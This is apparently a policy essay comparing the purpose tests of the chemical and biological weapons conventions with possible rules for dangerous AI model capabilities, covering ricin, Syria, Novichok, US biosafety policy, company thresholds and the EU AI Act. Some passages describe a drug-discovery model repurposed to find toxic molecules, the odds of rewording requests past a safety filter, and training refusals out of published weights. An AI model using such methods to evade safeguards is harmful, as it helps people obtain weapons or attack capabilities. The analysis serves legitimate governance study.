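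Any list the League had written would soon have been out of date. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist searching for new insecticides, made tabun, the first nerve agent. British chemists discovered a deadlier group in the 1950s, also while working on pesticides.

Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, and all three are now important in commercial chemistry. Banning them outright would have closed factories, but leaving them off a list of banned chemicals would have let armies stockpile them. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, saw similar difficulties with listing biological agents. It recommended naming some as examples but discouraged attempts to list them all.

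Belgium tried to combine the approaches during the CWC negotiations. Its Committee on Disarmament paper, *Proposed definition of a chemical warfare agent and chemical munitions* (1980), argued that no single criterion was enough. It proposed starting from purpose, then adding measures of toxicity, descriptions of chemical structure and an open-ended list of names. The final treaty follows much the same plan, with purpose in the definition and names in an annex.

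### What the chemical schedules add

The annex sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which mainly determine who has to report and admit inspectors. A chemical on none of the lists can still be a weapon.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a guide for its staff, Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have been used as weapons and have little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals can be used as weapons or to make them, but also have small-scale civilian uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in large quantities.

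The rules are strictest for Schedule 1. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 C.F.R. Part 712* requires any American laboratory that plans to make more than 100 grams a year for research or medicine to give the government at least 200 days' notice. International inspectors routinely visit every declared Schedule 1 facility. Under the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, they visit Schedule 2 and 3 plants only if the plants exceed certain amounts of those chemicals. They can also visit large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

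The schedules give inspectors something definite to count. They also give companies fair warning, since looking up a chemical's name is easier than predicting how an official would judge its purpose. But people often mistake the schedules for the ban itself. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, raises the concern that AI could help people discover classes of compound the convention does not cover. Such compounds would be missing from the schedules, but if they were toxic and somebody made them as weapons, the purpose criterion would cover them from the start.

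### How the test differs from a rule about intent

The Texas attorney general has to show that an AI developer intended something forbidden. The CWC instead treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless an exception applies. Under both conventions, a government holding a dangerous substance has to be able to explain why it has it and why it needs so much, although neither convention sets out a courtroom rule on the burden of proof.

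A sincere intention to use an agent for a permitted purpose is therefore not enough. If a defence laboratory held five tonnes of nerve agent that its director honestly intended for testing gas masks, the stock would still be a chemical weapon, because no testing programme needs that amount. An investigator can measure the stock without knowing the director's intent.

The Belgian paper of 1980 shows how negotiators expected the purpose test to work. Belgium thought a stockpile of a chemical with civilian uses would break the treaty if its size had no satisfactory economic explanation. For agents with only military uses, it thought a few hundred milligrams of each per year would be ample for its own protective research. It also recognized that an honest manufacturer might end up with far more than the market could explain, which would lead to endless arguments and distrust. Belgium therefore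 proposed requiring owners to declare such stocks and put them under international supervision.

The timing of intent matters less than it does under many intent rules, because both treaties ban retaining weapons as well as making them. A stockpile acquired for an innocent purpose can therefore become illegal later. If an army buys chlorine for its camps' water supply and later decides to drop it on a town, the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when its purpose changes, even if nobody has touched the tanks.

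### Differences between the two texts

The word "intended" appears in the CWC's test but not in the BWC's ban on agents and toxins. Under the CWC, a chemical must be intended for a permitted purpose, and its type and amount must suit that purpose. The BWC test relies more on external facts, since it depends on whether the type and quantity of an agent or toxin have a justification.

This could matter if officials secretly planned to murder someone with an ordinary hospital dose of a drug. Under the CWC, their intention would be enough to make the drug a chemical weapon. If they used a medical toxin instead, the BWC's wording would apply less clearly, because a hospital dose has an obvious peaceful justification. They would still violate the CWC, which also covers toxins.

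The BWC refers to hostile purposes in its separate ban on delivery equipment. Its list of permitted purposes is shorter and vaguer than the CWC's and does not mention law enforcement. *Military Importance of Natural Toxins and Their Analogs* notes that the BWC never defines a toxin. The CWC, by contrast, defines a toxic chemical at some length.

Quantity is weaker evidence of purpose in biology than in chemistry because a tiny sample of bacteria, unlike nerve agent, can grow into a large batch. Toxins don't multiply, but medicine is making large amounts of them easier to explain. In the 1990s, *Dilemmas of a dual-use technology* reported that worldwide consumption of toxins for therapy and research had risen from a few grams a year to hundreds of grams. It predicted that demand would reach tens to hundreds of kilograms, enough to hide a weapons programme behind a medical one.

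A purpose test can also make a rule too broad. Carol Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put toxic chemicals on the car, door handle and letterbox of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the CWC, since revenge is not a permitted purpose. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime. Justice Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but thought, rightly, that the law's words obviously covered what she did. Legislators who copy a treaty definition into criminal law need to decide how minor a crime they want it to cover.

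### Ricin in castor-oil factories

Castor beans contain ricin, a potent toxin listed in Schedule 1. They also yield castor oil, which manufacturers use in lubricants, paints and cosmetics. Oil producers know that the beans contain ricin but have no use for it. If crushing beans counted as producing ricin, this harmless industry would fall under rules written for nerve agents.

Officials struggled to decide at what point ricin production began. In December 1997 the OPCW's member states, citing technical difficulties, referred the problem to its Scientific Advisory Board (OPCW, *Reporting of Ricin Production*, 1997). The states wanted an answer within six months, but the Board did not adopt its advice until April 1999.

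The Board's vice-chairman described that advice in *The First Year of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* (Carpenter). The Board's members agreed that ricin belonged on Schedule 1 because its only uses at the time were in very small amounts for research. But they concluded that the duty to declare it begins only when somebody extracts it from the plant material. They advised against applying Schedule 1 reporting to castor-oil factories because "ricin is destroyed, not isolated" there.

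The Board also considered people who might misuse the beans. It thought monitoring every producer was neither worthwhile nor realistic, since some were individual farmers. It advised governments to encourage processing methods that destroy the toxin, and noted that an oil press inside a larger chemical complex would probably face the ordinary reporting rules for industry anyway.

The member states asked for more study and a meeting of experts before accepting this. On 18 May 2000 they decided that plants producing castor oil "should not be subject to the Convention's reporting procedures under Schedule 1" (OPCW, *Reporting of Ricin Production*, 2000). The two-sentence decision does not require any particular processing method.

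It also leaves the ban unchanged. Ricin extracted to poison people is a chemical weapon, even if it was extracted in an oil factory. Arms Control Law's *Gradually making sense of Syria's CW declarations* (2014) reported that Syria declared a plant dedicated to making ricin in July 2014. According to the Associated Press' *OPCW document*, Syria told the OPCW that it had disposed of all the ricin before the convention applied to Syria. The plant used the same raw material as an oil factory, but it isolated the toxin.

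The OPCW's castor-oil decision was sensible, but normal processing made it easier by removing the danger. The OPCW did not have to decide how to treat a useful industry that left behind large amounts of usable poison.

### By-products and low concentrations

Other parts of the CWC come closer to the harder problem of capabilities that nobody set out to build. A plant that makes a Schedule 1 chemical can count as a chemical weapons production facility, which its government must close and then destroy or convert. Article II exempts a plant if the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work and makes up no more than 3% of the total product, and if the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

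A plant with 1,000 tonnes of total product could include up to 30 tonnes of the dangerous chemical and stay within the 3 per cent limit, so inspection is an important part of the arrangement. The exemption protects only the plant. If its owner set the by-product aside for use as a poison, the by-product would be a chemical weapon under the ordinary test.

A purpose test is hard to apply to a by-product, because nobody intends it for anything. The exemption therefore depends on the purpose of the activity that produced it. American rules instead come close to testing the maker's intent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 C.F.R. Part 710* defines a by-product as something made "without a separate commercial intent" during work on another substance. Under that definition, a company that began selling its waste for profit could no longer call it a by-product.

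Under separate rules for weak mixtures, companies don't have to declare those containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, and the same limit applies to the weapon ingredients listed in Schedule 2. For the most toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, the convention's members lowered the limit in 2009 to 1%, or up to 10% if the yearly amount is small. These limits spare companies paperwork on products that would be difficult to turn into weapons, but making a dilute weapon is still banned.

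Governments make similar allowances for traces. In Britain, having a Schedule 1 chemical without a licence is an offence, but the UK National Authority (2025) may exempt contaminated clothing or soil if the contamination is not visible. The exemption still depends on the holder's purpose, which must be legitimate medical, analytical or research work, or destroying the samples.

### Chlorine in Syria and the Novichok agents

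Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. International teams removed or destroyed the chemical arsenal it declared but left its industrial chlorine, which is not on any of the treaty's schedules and which Syrians needed for clean water.

In 2014 and 2015, Syrian government forces dropped chlorine on three towns, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. Chlorine in a bomb already counted as a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the treaty did not need to be amended. But inspectors looking at chlorine in a water plant could not have told whether it would be used as a weapon.

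Russia then used its veto to end the joint investigation. In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave the organisation power to identify who had carried out chemical attacks. Several countries opposed the change, so the members had to vote on it, CBW Events reported. The OPCW's investigators later concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights until it resolved 19 problems with its original declaration, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, a record of that year's conference. The criterion defined what Syria was forbidden to do, but the members enforced it only years after people had died.

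The Novichok case tested how the criterion applied to new poisons. Soviet chemists developed this family of nerve agents in secret, and the schedules did not list the agents when governments signed the CWC in 1993. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a woman who later came across a discarded container of the poison died.

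The agent was already illegal as a weapon, but listing it would also require governments to declare any production and admit inspectors. In November 2019 the OPCW's members agreed to add several groups of these chemicals to Schedule 1. This was their first change to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020.

Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the schedules, so a ban based only on the updated list would not have covered it.

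### The dispute over incapacitating chemicals

The criterion works less well when governments disagree about the purposes. The CWC allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and most police forces want tear gas. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical under the treaty. If so, police can lawfully hold tear gas only in types and quantities that suit police work. An army that filled artillery shells with it could not credibly claim that the shells were for controlling demonstrations.

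Some governments wanted more powerful chemicals that would put people to sleep. In October 2002 armed militants took hundreds of hostages in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an anaesthetic gas related to fentanyl and then stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

Russia could argue that rescuing hostages is law enforcement. Opponents argued that nobody can control the dose each person breathes in a crowded room, and that research on such gases could provide cover for military programmes. Checking the quantity of gas would not settle this, because the amount might suit the operation even if the operation did not count as law enforcement.

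In December 2021 the OPCW's members decided by 85 votes to 10, with Russia opposed, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement under the CWC. The decision made the rule clearer for governments almost twenty years after the Moscow theatre siege, but it covers only aerosols.

### Chemical inspections and their limits

The CWC's inspectors have achieved a lot. *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that only the United States and Russia had officially acknowledged having chemical weapons before members made their declarations. By 2002, four countries had declared stocks at 33 sites, and eleven had declared 61 current or former production plants. Heydenrych reports that inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by August 2024.

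Inspectors spend most of their time at declared sites, which are the ones governments have told them about. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because an unconfirmed accusation would be embarrassing. Syria admitted inspectors and gave up a large arsenal, but still left serious questions unanswered.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

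The BWC has no comparable inspectorate. Britain's first draft, tabled in July 1969, would have banned the use of biological weapons as well as their production and possession, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*. It also let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use. The final text came from a Soviet redraft without that provision. A parliamentarian urged ministers to restore it (Hansard, 1971), but they didn't succeed. Member states instead received the right to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

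The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and could produce anthrax by the tonne. No peaceful purpose justified those quantities, so the programme failed the treaty's test, but other governments had no right to enter its facilities and measure what was there.

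In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned much more after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts who visited several sites in 1991 left convinced that the work was for weapons, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it the following year. Those visits suggest that inspections can help even in biology, though the visitors already had information from a defector about where to look.

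American biodefence projects raised a harder legal question. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had run it with harmless bacteria. The CIA had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon planned to make a small amount of a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described.

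The US government considered all this work defensive. That is easiest to accept for the factory, which grew nothing dangerous. A small sample of anthrax could also have a protective justification. The bomb was harder to defend, because the BWC bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile purposes or armed conflict in any quantity. Some American officials thought the tests broke the treaty, while government lawyers concluded that the defensive aim made them lawful. Other countries had to rely largely on Washington's word, because the United States had not mentioned the projects in the annual reports that BWC members exchange.

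Governments came close to adding inspections to the BWC. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have introduced declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote its ambassador, Donald Mahley, as saying that the traditional approach "is not a workable structure for biological weapons". According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, American officials feared, among other things, that inspections would create false confidence. Developing countries had objected to export controls.

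Mahley had a reasonable technical argument. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, staff can clean it before inspectors visit, and companies worry about losing commercial secrets. But without inspections, a country that complies has no good way to prove it. The BWC's members created a support unit in 2006 with an initial staff of three, while the OPCW employs several hundred people. In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to consider verification again, but the convention still had no inspection system when it turned fifty in March 2025.

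## Whether the weapons purpose test can work for AI models

An army that used an AI model to design a nerve agent for use in war would break the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans developing chemical weapons by any method. The model itself would still be legal, so governing models would take a new rule. The conventions' purpose test is an obvious template for that rule because governments already apply it to things that are both useful and dangerous.

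### AI used to make weapons

The two conventions cover most of what a weapons programme might do with AI. Both ban development, and both forbid governments to help anyone else get the weapons. A government that knowingly supplied a model for that purpose could be in breach even if it never handled any chemicals. The model itself would still not be a chemical weapon, because that term covers only toxic chemicals, their ingredients, the devices that release them and equipment designed for use directly with those devices.

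A 2022 experiment shows how much can depend on purpose. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model to make it search for poisonous molecules. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a working group on AI and the CWC, describes the result as tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical warfare agents. Drug designers want software that recognises toxicity so that they can avoid it, and the researchers only reversed that goal. They meant to demonstrate the danger and made none of the chemicals. If a defence ministry had run the same software to choose a weapon, it would have been developing a weapon, even though its files might have been identical to the researchers'.

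The ban therefore already covers weapons that AI helps to design. The OPCW working group is mostly concerned about detection. Thousands of chemical relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls, and software that works backwards from a molecule to its ingredients might find a route that uses only unscheduled chemicals. Because of these gaps in the schedules, routine industry reports and inspections might miss the ingredients. A government that made such a poison as a weapon would still have to declare it, and another member could demand an inspection.

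Automated laboratories could also leave less physical evidence. The working group cites a RAND study that identified 15 "cloud lab" organisations, whose customers send instructions over the internet for machines to carry out. A customer might never buy or handle the ingredients, so watching purchases would not be enough. The group suggests also watching for digital signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access and rapid work on new ingredients for no commercial reason.

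It also suggests that companies selling chemical-design software could check who their customers are and why they want the software, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before deployment. The OPCW can't order any of this because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It could keep a list of suppliers, warn them about the risks and contribute to certification standards. Checking a customer's reasons is a kind of purpose test, but a rule for models would have to examine the developer's purpose instead of the user's.

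### A purpose test for models

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans agents and toxins whose type and quantity have no peaceful justification. A version for AI might ban developing, keeping or supplying a model with a dangerous ability whose kind, level or accessibility has no peaceful justification. This wording, the two readings of it below, the substitutes for type and quantity, and the results for the coding model are extrapolations from the treaty, not published proposals.

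Such a rule would avoid the main weakness of intent-based laws. Even if the coding company truthfully said that it never aimed to build hacking ability, it would still have to explain why it was keeping the ability and who could use it. Because the rule covers keeping as well as developing, it would apply on the day the test team reported the ability. The safety researcher who trains a small model to hack would have a good answer, since the model is weak, its purpose is protective and nobody else has access. The rule would also not need a list of forbidden abilities, which might go out of date.

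The result then depends on what the developer has to justify. If it is the model as a whole, the coding company can say that its model repairs software for thousands of customers. Any general-purpose model has some such use, however dangerous its other abilities are. The test would apply only to products like WormGPT, which have little purpose apart from crime and which an intent-based rule already covers.

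If the developer must justify each dangerous ability, it has a harder case to make. This reading is closer to the conventions, which apply to each substance rather than to the whole factory. A company with five tonnes of nerve agent can't justify it by pointing out that the same site makes fertiliser. The coding company would have to explain why anyone needs a model that can break into a defended network. It could reasonably reply that defenders need to attack their own networks to find the weak points, but that justifies some kinds of access to the model much better than others.

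| What the company does with the model | Justifying the whole model | Justifying the hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it on secure servers for testing and defence | Passes | Passes |
| Gives monitored access to vetted network defenders | Passes | Probably passes |
| Sells access to anyone, with attack requests blocked | Passes | Depends on how well the blocking works |
| Sells access to anyone, with no blocking | Passes | Probably fails |
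| Publishes the weights | Passes | Very likely fails |

The company might also argue that the hacking ability is justified because nobody can build a good coding model without it. If a regulator fully accepted that argument, the stricter reading would permit the same models as the lenient one, but fully rejecting it would mean banning strong coding models. A workable rule would have to accept the argument as a reason for having the ability but not for giving it to everybody, so in practice the test would mostly regulate access. Customers could then use the model to repair their software without being able to use it to break into systems, provided the company can reliably block requests for break-ins.

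### What could replace "type and quantity"

In a purpose test for AI models, the type of ability would matter less than the type of chemical does for weapons. Some nerve agents have almost no peaceful use, so a large stock of one needs little further investigation. Few abilities of a general model have so little peaceful use. Designing a more contagious virus may come close, but breaking into networks does not, because security firms sell that service legally.

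Level of ability, which seems the natural substitute for quantity, can't play the same role in a purpose test for AI models. Peaceful demand for nerve agent levels off at the tiny amounts that protective research needs, but defenders' demand for hacking skill has no such limit, because they want to find every flaw that an attacker could find. As attackers get better, defenders can justify more skill. A regulator therefore could not name a level beyond which no honest user needs more. It could set a capability threshold above which a developer must justify access more carefully.

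The number of users is closer to quantity, but customers don't use up a model the way a waterworks uses up chlorine, so each new customer gets the whole ability. The amount of computing a customer can buy also matters, because many copies of a model can search for flaws at once. A cap on how many copies one customer may run against other people's systems is probably the closest equivalent to a limit on tonnage.

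Under the treaty's test, safeguards don't affect whether something is a chemical weapon. Five tonnes of nerve agent is still a chemical weapon, however securely it is stored. But a model's safeguards largely determine what a customer can do with it, so a purpose test for models would have to consider their combined effect. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attack requests. Someone who can reword a request 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting one through, if the attempts are independent. If the company closes the account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5%, but only if the person can't open another account, so an identity check may matter as much as the filter.

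Publishing the weights removes most of these controls. Anyone can then copy the files, run them privately and train the refusals away. Published weights are more like bacteria than chemicals, because one copy is enough to make any number more. A developer would have to justify giving the ability to the worst person likely to download it. That might be easy for a weak model, or for an ability that criminals can already get elsewhere.

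### Abilities that cannot be stored or destroyed separately

Weapons inspectors can seal a drum, weigh it and watch its contents burn, but they cannot seal off the coding model's hacking ability, because it is in the same weights as its ability to repair software. Retraining rarely removes an ability, so a company that can no longer justify having one can restrict access, spend heavily on a replacement that may have the same problem, or delete the model and lose a useful product. A rule ordering companies to destroy unjustified abilities would therefore usually require them to destroy the whole model.

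The CWC's exemption for plants with unavoidable by-products offers part of an answer. A regulator could borrow conditions from it and tolerate an unavoidable ability if the company declares it and lets outsiders check the security and the access rules. The exemption also sets a 3% limit, which can't be used here because nobody can measure hacking ability as a percentage of a model.

A model's purpose can also change much faster than a chemical's. To turn a town's chlorine into a weapon, soldiers have to move it and put it into something that will release it, whereas a customer can turn a coding model from defence to attack by typing a different instruction. This is a serious weakness in any rule that judges a model only once. The company does have one advantage over the waterworks, because it can record every request to a model on its servers. If the weights are published, there may be no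 record at all.

### The arms-control analogy

Writers on arms control disagree about how much its history helps with AI. Matthijs Maas argued in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) that nuclear history shows governments can restrain even weapons they value highly, and that organised groups of experts can help bring this about. He was writing about military AI, so his argument supports a test for commercial models only indirectly.

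Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth were more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They thought governments might agree to limit particular military uses of AI but were unlikely to ban military AI altogether, and they stressed how hard it is to verify what software can do. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued more generally that inspections work best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. When neither condition holds, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also exposes too many unrelated secrets. General-purpose AI seems to meet neither condition.

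That objection is very strong against a treaty under which rival governments inspect each other's models, but weaker against a national law. A government can require documents from a company in its own territory and doesn't have to worry that its own inspectors are foreign spies. Some relevant facts are also easy to see from outside the company, such as whether the weights are on the internet or whether a stranger can open an account.

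Commentary on the CWC tends to treat AI more as a strain on the treaty than as something to govern in the same way. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that AI worsens existing threats and adds new ones, but also helps governments check compliance. The OPCW working group takes a similar view. It comes closest to rules for models in its suggestions on certification and pre-deployment testing, and it drew the testing idea from research on biological design tools.

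### Peaceful research with dangerous results

Even in biology, the purpose test can miss dangers that nobody intended to create. In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia reported that they had altered a mousepox virus in the hope of making mice infertile and so controlling mouse plagues. The virus instead killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some that had been vaccinated. The work had a peaceful purpose and used small quantities, so the BWC did not forbid it.

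American officials have treated such research as a separate problem. A note to an earlier oversight policy in the Federal Register (2014) says that laws against biological weapons, with their test of types and quantities, complement the oversight of peaceful but risky work. That oversight depends largely on what experts expect an experiment to produce. The wording of the oversight policy has changed twice since 2024.

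The policy that the United States Government (2024) published in May covered federally funded work on certain agents if researchers could reasonably anticipate one of several listed results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment. A result met this standard if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They didn't need to be confident of it, but a highly unlikely result did not count. For work that the policy covered, the researcher's institution had to weigh the risks and benefits and draft a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency had to approve the plan before the experiments could go ahead.

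The policy also required researchers who discovered during an experiment that their work might fall within its scope to stop, tell the institution and the funder, and go through the same assessment. This rule would not have applied to the Australian experiment, even with American funding, because mousepox was not among the agents the policy covered.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), defines dangerous research as work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" a listed result. This definition covers what researchers intend and what they produce, but no longer what experts foresee. If experts thought an experiment was risky but nobody had designed it to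 produce a listed result, the definition would not cover it until that result appeared. In July 2025, the congressional analyst Kuiken (2025) wrote that research was still governed by the policies that the 2024 version was meant to replace.

### What applies now

The replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It restores foresight as a criterion by adding it to the order's wording, and covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven results and that could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026).

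| | What brings research within the rule | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy | Experts would anticipate a listed result, or it occurs | Assessment, and approval of a plan to reduce the risk |
| May 2025 order | The research seeks or achieves a listed result | Suspension of federal funding |
| July 2026 policy | The research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed result | Ban on federal funding |

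Research with a lower chance of a listed result goes to a new independent review body before it can receive funding. For this group the policy reuses the 2024 definition almost word for word, including the phrase "non-trivial likelihood". It doesn't define "substantial risk", so researchers can't easily tell whether their work needs review or is prohibited. It also drops the list of covered agents and applies to any biological agent.

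If funded work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to "recognize and report" an unanticipated result can lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. This gives researchers a reason to look for such results, which intent-based rules mostly don't. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work raises no such concern.

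The policy sets inconsistent deadlines for the transition. One part gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, which ran out on 17 November 2026, while another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main American funder of medical research, says that projects NIH has already flagged will stay paused until NIH's own requirements are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, says 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as warning that this policy could be too loose or too strict.

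None of this binds AI developers. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern. The 2024 version had only encouraged institutions to oversee such work. Under the new policy, scientists must follow the rules if they plan to make an agent that a model designed. A government group will also monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also noted that the policy refers to the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects.

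### The coding model and what experts expect

A legislature could borrow the 2024 wording for AI and replace the list of biological results with a list of dangerous abilities. This too is an extrapolation, since the American policies do not do this. Before training, the coding company would have to ask whether experts would see a non-trivial likelihood that the model could break into networks. After Claude Mythos Preview, they plainly would. The company would then have to plan its tests, security and access rules in advance, and it could not avoid this duty by saying that it had other aims or had never thought about hacking.

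The low bar suits a duty to prepare, but it would be a poor basis for prison sentences, because a company could meet it by doing ordinary work that everyone agrees is useful. It would also cover nearly every large general-purpose model, so it would do little to separate risky projects from safe ones. That is tolerable when few companies can afford to train such models, but less so for the many small firms that adapt a finished one.

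The borrowed rule would handle unexpected abilities better than the purpose test does. If the company tested a snapshot halfway through training and found an ability on the list, it would have to pause and assess the risk before continuing. It could pause more easily than a laboratory with a live virus, since a stored snapshot can't infect anyone, although thieves could still copy it.

A legislature would also need a different means of enforcement. The United States enforces its biology policy mainly through conditions on federal funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require further legislation. The coding company pays for its own training, so the threat of losing a research grant would not deter it.

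## Rules triggered by test results or computing power

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which further duties or restrictions begin. A rule with such a threshold applies to the coding company because its model can break into networks, regardless of what the company wanted or experts expected. Regulators don't have to work out anyone's state of mind, but somebody has to test the model. Under most laws, who must do that depends on the number of computing operations a developer uses in training.

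### How a capability threshold works

Whoever writes the rule first names an ability, such as breaking into computer networks. "Good at hacking" is too vague to test, so they also set a level, such as capturing a replica of a defended network, without human help, in at least three attempts out of ten. If the model reaches that level in testing, the developer takes on duties such as guarding the weights more closely, selling only to vetted customers or not releasing the model.

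With only ten attempts, luck affects the result. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would reach at least three successes in about a third of such tests. A model's skill can also grow between tests. A cautious rule therefore adds a lower warning level, at which the company starts preparing safeguards so that they are ready when the model reaches the main level.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed an early version of such rules for the whole industry. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research and development. Other developers would hear about the capabilities and pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Companies have since adopted the testing and the thresholds, but not the shared pause.

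A threshold, like a rule based on knowledge, gives the coding company no reason to test for hacking ability unless the law also requires it to.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy has two main levels for each dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense for hacking, since a model that can attack hardened targets could do damage from inside the company.

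OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (December 2026) supported that rating in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy ...". Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, the network had no active defenders, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI still sells GPT-6.2 Astra because its Critical level triggers safeguards rather than a ban.

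Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic (November 2026) said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A threshold of this kind would apply to the coding company before training began, because its engineers would already expect the model to have some hacking ability.

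Outsiders can repeat a test but can't easily check an expectation. The evaluation group METR saw some of Anthropic's internal data and judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't determine whether METR is right.

A company can also change its own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it first says publicly that it is doing so. Competitors might reasonably see that as a warning, but a law would normally keep applying to OpenAI whatever its rivals did.

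### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators judge with technical tools and methods. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

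So the EU compares models with each other instead of listing dangerous abilities, which spared legislators from having to predict every ability that might matter. But the definition measures how advanced a model is, which only roughly matches how dangerous it is. Suppose the coding model equals the best models at hacking this year. In two years it may be far behind them and still be able to break into the same networks, if their owners haven't improved the defences. Under the definition alone, its capabilities would no longer count as high-impact.

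In practice the compute threshold is the main trigger, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. A provider can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The coding company's challenge would probably fail because of its own test report.

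The Commission can also classify a model below the computing threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The first criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* are the number of parameters (the model's weights), the training data and the computation. The Act's full list also includes test results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. This power could cover a small model that turned out to be very good at hacking, if somebody told the Commission about it.

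Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, and Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds heavier duties, such as testing and incident reporting, only for models with systemic risk. None of these articles sets a test score that bars a provider from selling a model.

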